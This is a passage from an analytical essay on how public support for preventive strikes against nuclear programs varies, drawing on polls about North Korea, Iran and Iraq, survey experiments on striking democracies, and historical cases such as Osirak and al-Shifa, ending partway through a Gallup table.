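In Quinnipiac's poll, 46% of Republicans supported a preemptive strike. Two weeks earlier, 30% of Republicans had told the Post and ABC that the United States should strike first. iMediaEthics argued that many Republicans didn't realize "preemptive" meant attacking first. That may be right, but Quinnipiac also left out the option of waiting, which could explain the gap by itself.

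Support for force depended just as much on conditions in polls from the earlier crises. In 1994, when North Korea was refusing inspections of a nuclear plant, 48% supported allied military action to make it comply, according to an ABC News poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Dilemma*. *U.S. Public Favors Negotiating With North Korea* (2003), a report by the University of Maryland program PIPA, found that in January 2003, 45% thought the United States had the right to bomb a North Korean power plant that it believed was making nuclear weapons, while 51% thought it did not. But 76% agreed that the UN Security Council had the right to authorize force to stop a country from acquiring nuclear weapons.

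### Whether people take the danger into account

In the 2017 Post-ABC poll, 82% of Americans said that striking North Korea first would risk a larger war in East Asia, and 69% called the risk major. When Ipsos asked how many South Korean civilians North Korea could kill in two days with conventional weapons, 26% picked the right answer of 300,000, 22% picked a million, 18% picked a number that was too low, and the remaining third didn't know. So not everyone who supported a strike assumed that few people would die.

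Mentioning deaths doesn't seem to have reduced support much either. Ipsos warned respondents of thousands of deaths and found 41% support, almost identical to the 40% the Chicago Council found without a warning. The comparison is loose because the pollsters and dates differ, and Ipsos didn't specify whether the dead would be Americans.

Gallup said in 2017 that support for force could rise if Americans came to see diplomacy as futile. Americans lost hope in diplomacy without becoming more hawkish. By 2020, only 13% expected negotiations to make North Korea give up its weapons, and about three in ten supported airstrikes, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Have Three Cannots on North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*.

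The Council's July 2025 figures are similar. In *Americans Ready to Engage North Korea, Continue to Support US-South Korea Ties*, Friedhoff (2025) reports that 32% supported military action to force North Korea to disarm, up from 24% in August 2024, while 76% preferred to focus on other problems. Only 49% still called the program a critical threat, the lowest share since the Council began asking in 2015, even though North Korea had kept improving its weapons. Many Americans seem to have got used to a danger that they can't remove without unacceptable consequences.

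### The 2019 experiment

Haworth and colleagues tested the effect of retaliation directly, with a survey experiment. In February 2019 YouGov showed their vignette, written as a news article, to a representative sample of 3,000 Americans. In the story, North Korea has resumed testing a missile that can carry nuclear warheads to the continental United States, and officials in Washington are debating a large "preventive" airstrike to destroy its nuclear capabilities. Six randomly chosen groups read different versions:

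- A conventional strike has a 90% chance of destroying North Korea's ability to retaliate. If it fails, retaliation could kill up to 13,500 Americans and 305,000 people in South Korea.
- The odds are the same, but retaliation could also hit three American cities and kill another 300,000 Americans.
- The conventional strike has only a 50% chance of success, with the three cities again at risk.
- The strike is nuclear and has a 90% chance of success. It would kill 15,000 North Koreans, the same number as the conventional strikes.
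- The nuclear strike would kill 1.1 million North Koreans, including a million civilians.
- North Korea has also attacked a U.S. Navy ship and killed 46 sailors, and the United States would respond with conventional weapons.

Everyone then answered two questions: whether they would prefer to launch the strike, and whether they would approve if the president ordered it anyway.

In all five versions without the attack on the ship, most people preferred not to strike. But putting American cities at risk did not reduce support. Preference for a strike and approval of one both rose slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. Some respondents may have taken North Korea's ability to hit American cities as a reason to act. One reasoned that a strike carried a 10% chance of retaliation, but that a future attack was certain without one.

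The odds of success mattered much more. When they dropped from 90% to 50%, preference for the strike fell from 41% to 23%. Multiplying the chance of failure by the possible American deaths gives about 1,350 expected deaths in the first version, 31,350 in the second and, if the third group read the same death tolls as the second, 156,750 in the third. Support did not fall between the first and second versions, though expected deaths rose 23-fold, but it nearly halved between the second and third, when they rose fivefold.

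Fear of retaliation may not explain all of that drop. A strike with even odds of success is more likely to bring retaliation, but respondents may have rejected it simply because it could easily leave North Korea with its weapons.

Making the strike nuclear did not significantly reduce support, and neither did raising the death toll from 15,000 North Koreans to 1.1 million. A third of respondents preferred the nuclear strike that would kill 15,000 people, and half would approve if the president ordered it. Each group had at most 500 people, so a real drop of several points could have gone undetected.

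Many people overestimate the chance that a strike would succeed. A third of respondents who received no odds thought a conventional strike had at least a 75% chance of destroying all of North Korea's nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, has said there is no conceivable way to do that from the air, because nobody knows where all the weapons are. 74% of respondents thought it likely that American defenses could shoot down three nuclear missiles. People with either belief were much more likely to prefer a strike, though support for military action may also make people more optimistic.

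38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) objected that yes-or-no questions about military action leave out the option of diplomacy. Few people choose airstrikes from a list of options, so the experiment probably overstates support for a strike, but the objection matters less for comparisons between the groups.

### Is there a fixed hawkish minority?

Haworth and colleagues describe a large hawkish minority, more than a third of the public, who approve of a preventive strike almost regardless of the details. Each respondent read only one version of the scenario, so the results don't show that the same people would still approve after reading about a million civilian deaths. Average approval held steady across the versions partly because different people reacted in opposite ways.

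Respondents split most clearly over the death penalty. Among those who opposed it, the share who preferred the nuclear strike fell from 26% to 7% when the death toll rose to 1.1 million. Among those who favored it, the share rose from 38% to 49%, although that increase could be due to chance. If six in ten respondents favored the death penalty, the overall averages would be 33% and 32%, so the higher death toll would appear to have made no difference. Haworth and colleagues suggest that some supporters want retribution, and *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) also links punitive attitudes to support for nuclear strikes.

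When the strike had a 50% chance of success, only 23% of respondents still preferred it, including 44% of Trump's supporters and 8% of everyone else. So the share of Americans who would attack at almost any risk looks closer to a quarter than a third, and in 2019 most of them supported Trump.

Republican support has also changed over time. According to Friedhoff's figures, the share of Republicans who favored military action to disarm North Korea fell from 51% in 2021 to 29% in 2023, the same as among Democrats, then rose to 40% in 2025. North Korea's ability to retaliate did not rise and fall over those years. The changes may have more to do with who was president and how often North Korea was in the news.

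### Opinion in South Korea and Japan

South Koreans would probably suffer first from any retaliation. In April 1994 their defense minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told U.S. Defense Secretary William Perry that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2014).

There is little direct polling of allied publics on the use of force. In Gallup International's *North Korea Crisis*, a snap poll in several countries, respondents had to choose between a diplomatic and a military solution. In South Korea, 34% chose the military solution, compared with 49% in Japan. Distance may explain some of the difference, since Japan is out of range of the artillery that threatens Seoul. Many South Koreans also have family ties to the North or hope for reunification. Because respondents had only two options, the poll probably overstates how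 many people in either country wanted a war.

More recently, South Korean pollsters have tended to ask about getting nuclear weapons instead. The Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026) found a record 80% in favor of a South Korean bomb in February 2026, and 63% in favor even if it brought international sanctions. Gallup Korea found 65% in favor in August, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Only 39% in that poll thought the North could start a war, and 58% of those who saw no such danger still wanted the weapons. Gallup Korea inferred that many people see the bomb as a deterrent. Support for a South Korean bomb therefore doesn't necessarily indicate support for striking the North.

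Even after an attack, these publics' support for retaliation seems to have limits. In *Under the Umbrella*, Allison, Herzog and Ko (2022) showed Americans, Japanese and South Koreans emergency alerts about a North Korean missile attack on a U.S. ally. Support for nuclear retaliation was low in all three countries. It rose if North Korea had used nuclear weapons first, but remained limited.

South Korea's views also affect American opinion. In February 2003, 54% of Americans said they would favor moving toward military action if diplomacy failed, but support fell to 37% when they were told South Korea would be opposed (PIPA, *Americans on North Korea*, 2003). That 17-point drop is almost as large as the effect of worse odds in the 2019 experiment, although the same people answered both PIPA questions and may have guessed what the pollster was testing.

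### Threatening a state that can hit back

Americans are much more willing to fight North Korea if it attacks first. In the 2019 experiment, 52% preferred to strike after the attack on the Navy ship, and 69% favored a conventional response to an invasion of South Korea. Retaliation therefore has majority support, which bombing the nuclear program usually lacks. This gives a nuclear-armed government that follows American opinion reason to take threats of retaliation more seriously than threats to bomb its nuclear program.

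It can't safely dismiss the second, because half the respondents would have approved of a preventive nuclear strike that killed 15,000 people if the president had ordered it. A president might count on gaining that support after ordering a strike, as happened among Republicans in June 2025.

The target can still reduce public support for a strike in the attacking country. In the experiment, support did not fall when the target could hit American cities, but it did fall when the strike had a poor chance of success. Hiding and burying weapons may therefore reduce support more than boasting about missiles. A target can also endanger a nearby ally of the attacker so that the ally objects to a strike. Both considerations applied in 1994, when the CIA thought North Korea might have one or two bombs at most. American officials publicly rejected a strike because the facilities were deep underground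 and an attack would almost surely lead to war. Military planners expected as many as 18,000 allied casualties in the first few days of such a war, so North Korea could deter an attack largely with conventional forces.

The public also tends to pay attention late. In May 1994, only 20% of Americans knew that North Korea was threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Times Mirror Center's *Public Tunes Out Recent News* (1994). By September 2017, 83% told Gallup they were following the news about North Korea's weapons tests closely, but by then North Korea had a nuclear arsenal and missiles that could reach the United States. A leader who wants to threaten a nuclear program before it can produce a deterrent may have to do so when most voters have barely heard of the program.

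## What survey experiments show about who supports a preventive strike

Iran and North Korea differ in religion, location, military strength and much else, so comparing polls about them can't show which difference affects support for a strike. Survey experiments avoid this problem by asking about an invented country whose traits researchers can vary. In the best-known experiment, Tomz and Weeks compared support for striking democracies and autocracies. They wanted to know why democracies almost never fight each other, but their scenario is about bombing a nuclear program, and other researchers have reused it so often that it has become the standard test of support for a preventive strike.

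### A country six months from a bomb

Tomz and Weeks ran their experiment in 2010 with 762 British adults and about 1,270 Americans. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024) reproduce the scenario, slightly shortened, in *Separate but Unequal*. In it, a country is developing nuclear weapons and will have its first bomb within six months. It could then use its missiles to launch nuclear attacks anywhere in the world. Its motives are unclear, and it has refused all requests to stop. It hasn't attacked anyone and isn't known to be planning an attack, so bombing it would be a preventive strike.

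In the American version, Tomz and Weeks randomly varied four facts about the country:

- whether it was a democracy
- whether it had a military alliance with the United States
- whether it traded heavily with the United States
- how strong its conventional forces were

Each fact had two possible values, which makes 16 versions. The story includes alliances, trade and military strength because readers make assumptions about whatever it leaves out. Someone who reads that a country is a democracy may assume that it is also an American ally, and may oppose bombing it for that reason. Giving respondents separate, random information about alliances rules out that explanation.

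Respondents then read that an attack on the country's nuclear sites could prevent it from making any nuclear weapons, and said whether they favored one. Among Americans who read about a country that wasn't a democracy, 53.3% were in favor. Among those who read about a democracy, 41.9% were. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups:

41.9% − 53.3% = −11.4 percentage points

That figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 17 points. In Britain, support fell by 13.3 points, from 34.2% to 20.9%.

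The effect was therefore similar in the two countries, but overall support was higher in the United States. Americans were more willing to bomb a democracy than the British were to bomb a dictatorship.

### Why people are reluctant to bomb democracies

Tomz and Weeks also asked how threatening the country was, what a strike would cost, whether it would succeed, and whether it would be immoral. They then used mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of a treatment effect passes through a particular belief. The calculation multiplies two numbers. Suppose that calling the country a democracy lowers the share of people who feel threatened by 10 points, and that feeling threatened makes a person 40 points more likely to support a strike. The threat path would then account for 10% of 40 points, or 4 of the 11.4. (These inputs are invented for illustration.)

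The data suggested that threat and morality, rather than cost or success, explained the difference in support for striking democracies and dictatorships. People can still care about cost and success. In the 2019 North Korea experiment, for example, worse odds of success nearly halved support. But expected success can't explain the difference if people think a strike would go about equally well against either kind of country.

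The mediation results are also less certain than the 11.4-point effect. Tomz and Weeks randomized whether the country was a democracy, but they could not randomize respondents' beliefs about it. Some respondents may have first decided they disliked the idea of bombing a democracy and then described the country as harmless.

In *Human Rights and Public Support for War* (2020), Tomz and Weeks varied the target country's human rights record. People were less willing to attack a government that respected human rights, even though the dispute had nothing to do with human rights. Perceptions of threat and morality again helped explain the difference. People may like democracies partly because they expect them to treat their citizens decently.

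The public is therefore more willing to support bombing a brutal government, but that doesn't make the government's brutality a popular reason for bombing it. When National Security Action tested reasons for attacking Iran in early 2026, using force to protect protesters was less popular than a limited strike tied to nuclear negotiations.

### Does "democracy" make people picture a white country?

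The effect of democracy could still come from other assumptions people make about the country. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey repeated the experiment and asked people to guess what the country was like. Those who had read about a democracy were more likely to guess that it was wealthy, Christian, mostly white and an American ally.

Rathbun and colleagues argue that Americans are reluctant to bomb democracies mainly because they assume the people there are white. They tested this in April 2022 on 1,626 American adults, using the same nuclear scenario. A third of the respondents were told only whether the country was a democracy. The others were also told that its population was mostly white or mostly non-white. If assumptions about race explain the effect of democracy, specifying the population's race should change that effect.

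When respondents were told nothing about the country's race, calling it a democracy lowered support for a strike by 0.31 on a five-point scale. The drop was also 0.31 when the country was described as white and 0.19 when it was described as non-white, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rathbun and colleagues put more weight on the results after splitting the sample by ethnocentrism, the belief that one's own culture is superior. Among the more ethnocentric half, calling the country a democracy lowered support by 0.52, but the effect disappeared if the country was non-white. The less ethnocentric half made almost no distinction between democracies and other countries.

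Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalyzed the same data and disagreed. For race to explain the effect, two things must be true: the word "democracy" must make people think of a white country, and people must be less willing to bomb a white country. Neither has much support:

- Even when Dafoe and colleagues asked about race directly, only 16% of those who had read about a democracy thought a white majority was likely, compared with 6% of the others. When respondents described the country in their own words, none of them mentioned skin color.
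- Respondents in the 2022 survey were about as willing to bomb a mostly white country as a mostly non-white one. Rathbun and colleagues had predicted a difference before they collected the data, but barely mention in the article that they didn't find one.

Tomz and Weeks also point out a flaw in how Rathbun and colleagues interpret the result for white countries. Rathbun and colleagues expected no change when the country was described as white, because people already assume that democracies are white. But respondents who read about a dictatorship were also told it was white, which ought to have made them more reluctant to bomb it. The gap in support for bombing democracies and dictatorships should therefore have shrunk, but it stayed the same.

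Tomz and Weeks are defending their own finding here, but I see little in the data that helps the other side's main claim.

Non-white democracies may get somewhat less of the benefit of being a democracy, but they probably get most of it. In a second survey of 2,659 people, Rathbun and colleagues found that the effect of democracy was 45% smaller for non-white countries, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The remaining effect was about 0.3, as large as the full effect in their first survey.

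The reply deals only with race, so wealth and religion could still explain part of the effect. An earlier experiment by Johns and Davies found people more willing to use force against a Muslim country than a Christian one. Researchers have to separate these assumptions to explain peace among democracies, but they may not need to do so to predict how Americans will react to a threat against Iran, because Iran has none of the traits that make people hesitate.

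### The same experiment in seven countries

Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues ran the nuclear scenario in seven democracies, with about 3,000 respondents in each (*The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, 2024). This time the target country was never an ally or a major trading partner. The researchers also asked about joining an international mission against the nuclear sites, because people in countries with weak armed forces might reject any attack their own country would have to carry out.

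The table gives the results from the supplement to *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*. Support runs from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly favor).

| Country | Effect of calling the target a democracy | Average support for an attack | Average support for joining an international mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | −0.33 | 3.99 | 4.17 |
| United States | −0.24 | 3.42 | 3.91 |
| Germany | −0.24 | 2.59 | 3.14 |
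| Brazil | −0.21 | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Japan | −0.10 | 2.33 | 3.12 |
| Nigeria | −0.09 | 3.33 | 4.19 |
| India | −0.01 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| All seven | −0.18 | 3.21 | 3.75 |

Bassan-Nygate and colleagues describe the findings as highly generalizable. That is fair for the direction of the effect, since support for a strike was lower in every country when the target was a democracy, though in Nigeria and India the difference could be due to chance. The size of the effect varied much more, and they estimate that about 83% of the variation between countries reflects real differences rather than sampling error.

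The average effect, 0.18, was also less than half of the 0.40 that Tomz and Weeks found in the United States in 2010. If 0.40 on the scale corresponds to 11.4 percentage points, 0.18 corresponds to about 5. The conversion is rough, but 5 points is a better guess than 11 for the effect in a randomly chosen democracy.

Attitudes toward democracy may explain some of the variation. In the full sample, people who cared more about democratic norms distinguished more sharply between democracies and dictatorships. Indians scored lowest on that measure and Nigerians second lowest, while Israelis scored highest. Japan doesn't fit this pattern, because its respondents scored second highest but showed only a small effect.

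This finding may overlap with the claim that ethnocentric people drive the effect, although the two seem to conflict. One item in the ethnocentrism scale was "My culture should be the role model for other cultures." An American might agree out of a belief in white superiority or out of pride in American elections. Tomz and Weeks warn that answers to questions about "culture" can reflect attitudes to democratic politics.

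*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports a large survey experiment in China, where the public was also less willing to use force against democracies. Respondents may just have thought that democracies were less dangerous, since China isn't a democracy and they can't have been sparing a fellow one.

Differences in average support between countries are more useful for judging a threat than the treatment effects. Average support is 1.66 points higher in Israel than in Japan, a gap about nine times the average effect of democracy. A government with a nuclear program therefore has much more reason to worry about Israeli voters than Japanese ones, whether or not it is a democracy. Israel's figure may partly reflect its recent wars, and the samples came from an online panel that matched each population only on age and gender, but neither problem is likely to explain a gap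 that large.

Support was also higher in every country for joining an international mission than for striking alone. The average increase of 0.54 is three times the effect of democracy. The increase was largest in Nigeria and Japan, where people may doubt that their own forces could or should carry out a strike. Because everyone answered both questions, the increase isn't a randomized treatment effect, but it is consistent with the 2003 poll in which more Americans accepted the UN Security Council's right to authorize force than their own country's right to bomb.

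### Studies of nuclear weapons use

Several famous experiments on nuclear weapons sound as if they measure support for a preventive strike, but they ask about something else.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino told Americans that al-Qaeda was building nuclear weapons in a laboratory in Syria. Respondents chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike to destroy it. About one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90% chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance.

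Both options were strikes, so the experiment measured which weapon people would use, not whether they would attack at all. Al-Qaeda had also killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States in 2001, so few Americans would have seen an attack on its laboratory as unprovoked, and a terrorist group has no population or government that could object. The importance of success does carry over to other preventive strikes. Many people who preferred conventional weapons gave up that preference when the nuclear strike was more likely to work.

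#### The war with Iran that had already begun

Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) uses a scenario even further from a preventive strike, although it involves Iran and a secret nuclear facility. Sagan and Valentino wanted to recreate the choice President Truman faced in 1945. The 2026 successor, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, uses nearly the same story and prints a full version in its supplement. UN inspectors discover a covert Iranian nuclear weapons facility, and the United States tightens sanctions. Iranian jets then sink an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 sailors, the number of Americans who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States bombs Iran, demands its unconditional surrender and invades.

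At this point, respondents make their first decision: whether to continue the ground war or end it sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. The experiment includes no question about whether the United States should have bombed the nuclear facility before Iran attacked. Respondents could have opposed that earlier strike but still choose the nuclear bomb to save American soldiers, or have favored the strike but refuse to destroy a city.

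For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic and colleagues surveyed 2,957 Americans in September and October 2024 and varied the number of American troops who would die if the ground war continued. Support for a bomb that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians rose from 14% when the story didn't mention troop deaths to 50% when it predicted 40,000. The wish to protect troops would probably lower support for a preventive strike, since no American troops are dying before the strike and the strike itself may put them in danger.

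#### Punishment, party and gender

In the study by Slovic and colleagues, Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to prefer the bomb that would kill 100,000 people (44% to 21%). The researchers also scored respondents on eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty. Among the most punitive respondents, 47% of each party preferred that bomb.

Slovic and colleagues conclude that punitiveness explains most of the difference between the parties, but that may be too strong. Their eight questions on punitiveness include ones about gun rights, abortion, border closure and Confederate monuments, so a high score partly measures being a conservative Republican. Only 45 Democrats in that comparison scored high and only 13 Republicans scored low, so there are very few people with whom to separate the effect of party from that of punitiveness.

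Women were more likely than men to choose the nuclear strike in all ten surveys in which it reduced predicted troop deaths to zero, but men were more likely to choose it in the two surveys that didn't mention troop deaths. Since men are usually more hawkish in polls about war, this suggests that women were responding to the danger to the troops. A finding about who supports one kind of strike may therefore not hold for another.

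### How well vignettes predict opinion in a real crisis

The 2010 experiment isn't much use to a leader as a forecast, because its accuracy varies with the country, the week and the pollster. It found 53% support among Americans for bombing an undemocratic country's nuclear sites. That is close to the 49% the Chicago Council found in 2026 for airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, but well above the 40% the Council found for North Korea's in 2017. YouGov's figures imply about 20% approval for bombing Iran's facilities just before the June 2025 raid, more than 30 points below the experiment's result.

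The figure is high partly because the vignette makes the strike look easy. Respondents read that an attack could prevent the country from making any nuclear weapons, but nothing about retaliation. Most Americans have expected real strikes on Iran or North Korea to risk a wider war. The vignette also doesn't mention a president. When Trump announced the 2025 raid, Republican approval rose by about three times the effect of democracy in the original experiment.

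Making the story more realistic might help. An article on the blog Political Violence at a Glance notes that mock news stories resemble the way people learn about foreign crises, but that respondents may be less likely to read them carefully than a short list of facts. A longer story wouldn't make up for the lack of a real president, though, and naming one would make it harder to tell whether people were judging the strike or the person ordering it.

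Leaving the country unnamed has a similar drawback. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* finds that around 20% of respondents in Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine pictured a specific country even when the researchers encouraged them not to. The other 80% may be a bigger problem for predicting support in a real crisis, because they judged a country with no history and would probably have held opinions about the real one for years.

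Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than absolute levels of support. The effect of the target being a democracy has the same sign in Britain, China and all seven countries of the replication. American estimates of it range from 0.24 to 0.56 on the five-point scale, so even for this comparison the direction is much more certain than the size. The comparisons also depend on people noticing the detail that the experiment varies, and in a real crisis, voters who never hear about a target's elections can't be influenced by them.

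Measured support also depends on whether researchers ask people what they would choose or what they would accept. In the North Korea experiment, more people would have approved of a nuclear strike than preferred one. Ju and Byun found the same pattern in China, according to Lewis's research digest *Trigger Warning* (2024). Many Chinese respondents personally disliked the idea of using nuclear weapons but would support their leaders' decision to use them.

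## Support for force when the target has attacked no one

The country in the 2010 vignette has attacked no one, and just over half of Americans supported bombing it if it wasn't a democracy. The survey didn't test how many more would have agreed if the country had first attacked an American target, such as an embassy. Polls on real military operations give some idea, because they cover strikes that followed an attack, strikes over suspected weapons, and at least one that involved both.

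### Restraining an aggressor or replacing a government

In 1992 the political scientist Bruce Jentleson argued that Americans judge a military operation mainly by its principal policy objective. They are much more willing to use force to stop a state's aggression, an objective he called foreign policy restraint, than to change who governs another country. In *Still Pretty Prudent* (1998), Jentleson and Britton added humanitarian intervention as a third objective and concluded that an operation's objective explained support better than national interests, elite cues, risk or allied participation.

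In some of the best-known cases, Americans supported force more when the aim was to repel an invasion than when it was to change a government. Gallup (1999) found 79% approval in January 1991 for going to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. About half of Americans approved of invading Grenada in 1983 to remove a government, and 46% initially approved of sending troops to Haiti in 1994 to restore one. However, the Gulf War followed a long public build-up, with resolutions from the UN and Congress, so the difference of about 30 points isn't all due to the objective.

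*Victory Has Many Friends* (Eichenberg 2005) compared 22 episodes from the early 1980s to the occupation of Iraq. Support still depended heavily on the objective, but it also depended on the operation's risk, likely casualties, other countries' involvement and the chance of success. That broader account fits the Iran polls better. In early 2026, overthrowing Iran's government was slightly more popular as a goal than the military action itself.

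Stopping a weapons program only partly fits Jentleson's definition of restraint. It aims to limit the danger a country poses to others, but he defines restraint as a response to aggression, and here the government is only building something on its own territory. Hurley (2026), in *Does U.S. public opinion support President Trump on the war in Iran?*, argues that Americans could in principle accept stopping an Iranian bomb as a defensive aim. In her view, the Trump administration undercut that argument by announcing five objectives at the start, including encouraging Iranians to overthrow their government. George W. Bush's administration also set out to remove a government in 2003, but it consistently presented the invasion of Iraq as defense.

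Military action can be unpopular even when its aim sounds defensive. In September 2013, a few weeks after Syria killed hundreds of people near Damascus with nerve gas, Gallup asked about military action to reduce Syria's ability to use chemical weapons. Syria had not used these weapons on Americans, and only 36% of respondents favored action while 51% opposed it, according to HuffPost. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that no military action in the previous fifteen years had started with such low support in Gallup's polls.

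### Osirak, 1981

Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor is the clearest historical example of a preventive strike on a program that could produce weapons. In its official statement two days later, the Israeli government said that the reactor was designed to produce atomic bombs and that Israel would be their target, but it did not claim that an attack was imminent.

Americans were evenly divided on whether Israel was justified in attacking Iraq. In a CBS/New York Times survey of 1,433 people on June 22–27, about two weeks after the raid, 39% said it was and 39% said it was not. Beal (1981) lists the survey in *Public Opinion Digest*, a set of poll summaries for senior White House staff.

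Only 18% thought the United States should punish Israel for the raid, and 68% preferred to take no action. Even among those who thought the raid was unjustified, at least half did not favor punishing Israel. President Reagan had already approved a similar policy on June 12, which was to condemn Israel harshly while resisting calls to punish it, according to *Osirak Air Raid*, a University of Maryland document collection.

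These answers may overstate Americans' support for carrying out such a raid themselves. The attack had already destroyed the reactor, all the Israeli aircraft had returned, and no Americans had been in danger. But Beal's summary of the question mentions only an "attack on Iraq". If the pollsters also left out the reactor, they may have missed some people who would have supported a strike on a nuclear site.

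Shortly before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the Ronald Reagan Institute asked Americans about targeted Israeli airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities if diplomacy failed. Fox News' *Nearly half of Americans back Israeli airstrikes on Iran, poll shows* reports that 45% supported the strikes and 37% opposed them. Among people with an opinion, 55% were in support, compared with 50% on a similar question in 1981.

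The raid came three weeks before Israel's general election, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin's opponents suspected that he had timed it for the vote. In a poll just before the raid, Begin's Likud trailed Labor by 42 seats to 43. Likud led by 46 or 47 seats to 40 in a poll just after it, according to JTA's *Latest Poll Shows Likud Well Ahead of Labor Party* (1981).

Likud had already been gaining for months, so the raid may not explain all of that apparent rally effect. Time's *Attack* cites another poll from before the raid in which Likud led Labor by 38% to 33%, after trailing by 14% to 44% in January. It partly credits Begin's tough stance on Syrian missiles in Lebanon. In the election, Likud won 48 seats and Labor won 47. The raid clearly didn't ruin Begin and may have won him a few seats, but voting intentions only indirectly measure what Israelis thought of it.

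### Al-Shifa, 1998

On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people, 12 of them Americans. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials said the plant made an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Sudan denied it, The Irish Times reported in *Condemnation by Yeltsin tarnishes strong popular support for US strikes*. The American case rested largely on a single soil sample, and the United States never proved it in public.

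On its own, the bombing of al-Shifa resembled a preventive strike, because the target was a commercial factory that might have been helping to make a weapon. But President Clinton announced it together with the attack on the camps and presented both as a response to the embassy bombings. In *Remarks in Martha's Vineyard, Massachusetts, on Military Action Against Terrorist Sites*, Clinton (1998) said, "Today we have struck back," though he also mentioned the threat that the targets posed.

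Americans approved by a wide margin:

| Poll | Approve | Disapprove | Approval among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 20 | 66% | 19% | 78% |
| CBS/New York Times, after the strikes | 70% | 16% | 81% |
| Los Angeles Times, August 22 | 75% | 16% | 82% |

The CBS figure comes from CBS News' *Poll* and the last row from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Raids Get Broad Support; Clinton Issues Not Significant*. Most of the difference between the three polls disappears if we exclude people with no opinion, who were more common on the first night.

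Most people approved of the strikes despite two serious doubts. Clinton had admitted to an affair with Monica Lewinsky three days earlier, and 38% of the Los Angeles Times' respondents thought the scandal had played at least some part in the decision. Since 75% approved of the strikes, at least a third of the people who suspected this must have approved anyway. And 84% thought the strikes were likely to bring a retaliatory attack on American soil. In polls about North Korea, a similar share expected a first strike to risk a wider war, but most opposed striking first. Americans seem to accept the risk of retaliation more readily when they think they are already responding to an attack.

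These polls don't show that respondents would have supported bombing a medicine factory on suspicion. The Gallup and Los Angeles Times questions both referred to "terrorist facilities" in Sudan and Afghanistan. A respondent who knew only what the pollster said had no reason to think that one of the sites was a working pharmaceutical plant, or that anyone disputed the intelligence. The pollsters also asked about both countries in the same question, so people who supported hitting al-Qaeda's camps had to approve of both strikes or neither.

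A government may therefore win public support for bombing a dubious target more easily just after an attack, particularly if it bombs a less dubious one the same night.

### Iraq, 2002–03

Much of the support for war with Iraq existed before the Bush administration spent months arguing that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. RAND's *Americans Will Back Military Action Overseas If They Believe the United States* (2005) describes a review of more than 100 polls from 1991 to the early fall of 2002. A majority supported using ground troops to overthrow Saddam Hussein in every one of them.

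Iraq hadn't attacked the United States, but it had invaded Kuwait in 1990, fought American troops in 1991, and spent the following decade obstructing UN weapons inspectors. Many Americans also believed that Iraq had attacked them, which made the invasion partly retaliation in their eyes. In a Washington Post poll in August 2003, 69% thought it likely that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved in the September 11 attacks, though there was no good evidence that he had.

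Support was high when the war began and fell slowly after American troops failed to find the weapons. Hogenboom-Jones reports in *Approval of Iran War in Historical Context* that approval dropped from 76% at the start to 60% nine months later.

Approval fell much less than people's earlier answers implied. In January 2003, only 46% considered Iraq's ability to make banned weapons, by itself, a reason for military action, and only 29% saw a reason for it if inspectors found no program. By the end of the year, searchers had found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program, yet six in ten still approved of the decision to go to war. The questions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that once their country is at war, people don't apply the conditions they set beforehand.

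Some supporters of the Iraq War wrongly believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found there. PIPA combined several polls from the summer of 2003 and found that 22% of Americans believed this. Nearly half thought the United States had found clear evidence that Hussein was working closely with al-Qaeda. Among people who held neither belief and knew that most of the world opposed the war, only 23% supported it. The beliefs may have produced some of the support, but supporters also had a motive to believe that the war was justified.

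Others found new reasons to support the war. American troops had removed a brutal dictator, and someone who approved in December 2003 could have been thinking of that rather than the weapons.

It is hard to tell how much of the decline in support for the Iraq war came from the failure to find weapons and how much from the occupation's other problems. Nearly 500 American soldiers had died in Iraq by the end of 2003, and RAND dates the decline to the months after Bush declared major combat over in May. In June 2004, a majority told Gallup for the first time that the war had been a mistake. By then the chief American weapons hunter, David Kay, had testified that the prewar intelligence was wrong, but that spring had also brought some of the worst fighting of the war and the photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib. A successful invasion with few casualties might have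 kept its support even if no weapons were found.

### Gallup's comparison of military actions

Since 1983, Gallup has asked Americans whether they approve of particular military actions. The table shows most of the actions relevant to provocation. The figures for 1991 and December 1998 come from the 1999 report, and all the others except the one for Iran come from Gallup's *U.S. Support for Syria Strikes Rates Low in Historical Context* (2017).

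| Military action | What led to it | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2001 | September 11 attacks | 90% | 5% |
| Iraq, January 1993 | Violations of UN resolutions | 83% | 9% |
| Iraq, 1991 | Invasion of Kuwait | 79% | 15% |
| Iraq, 2003 | Suspected weapons | 76% | 20% |
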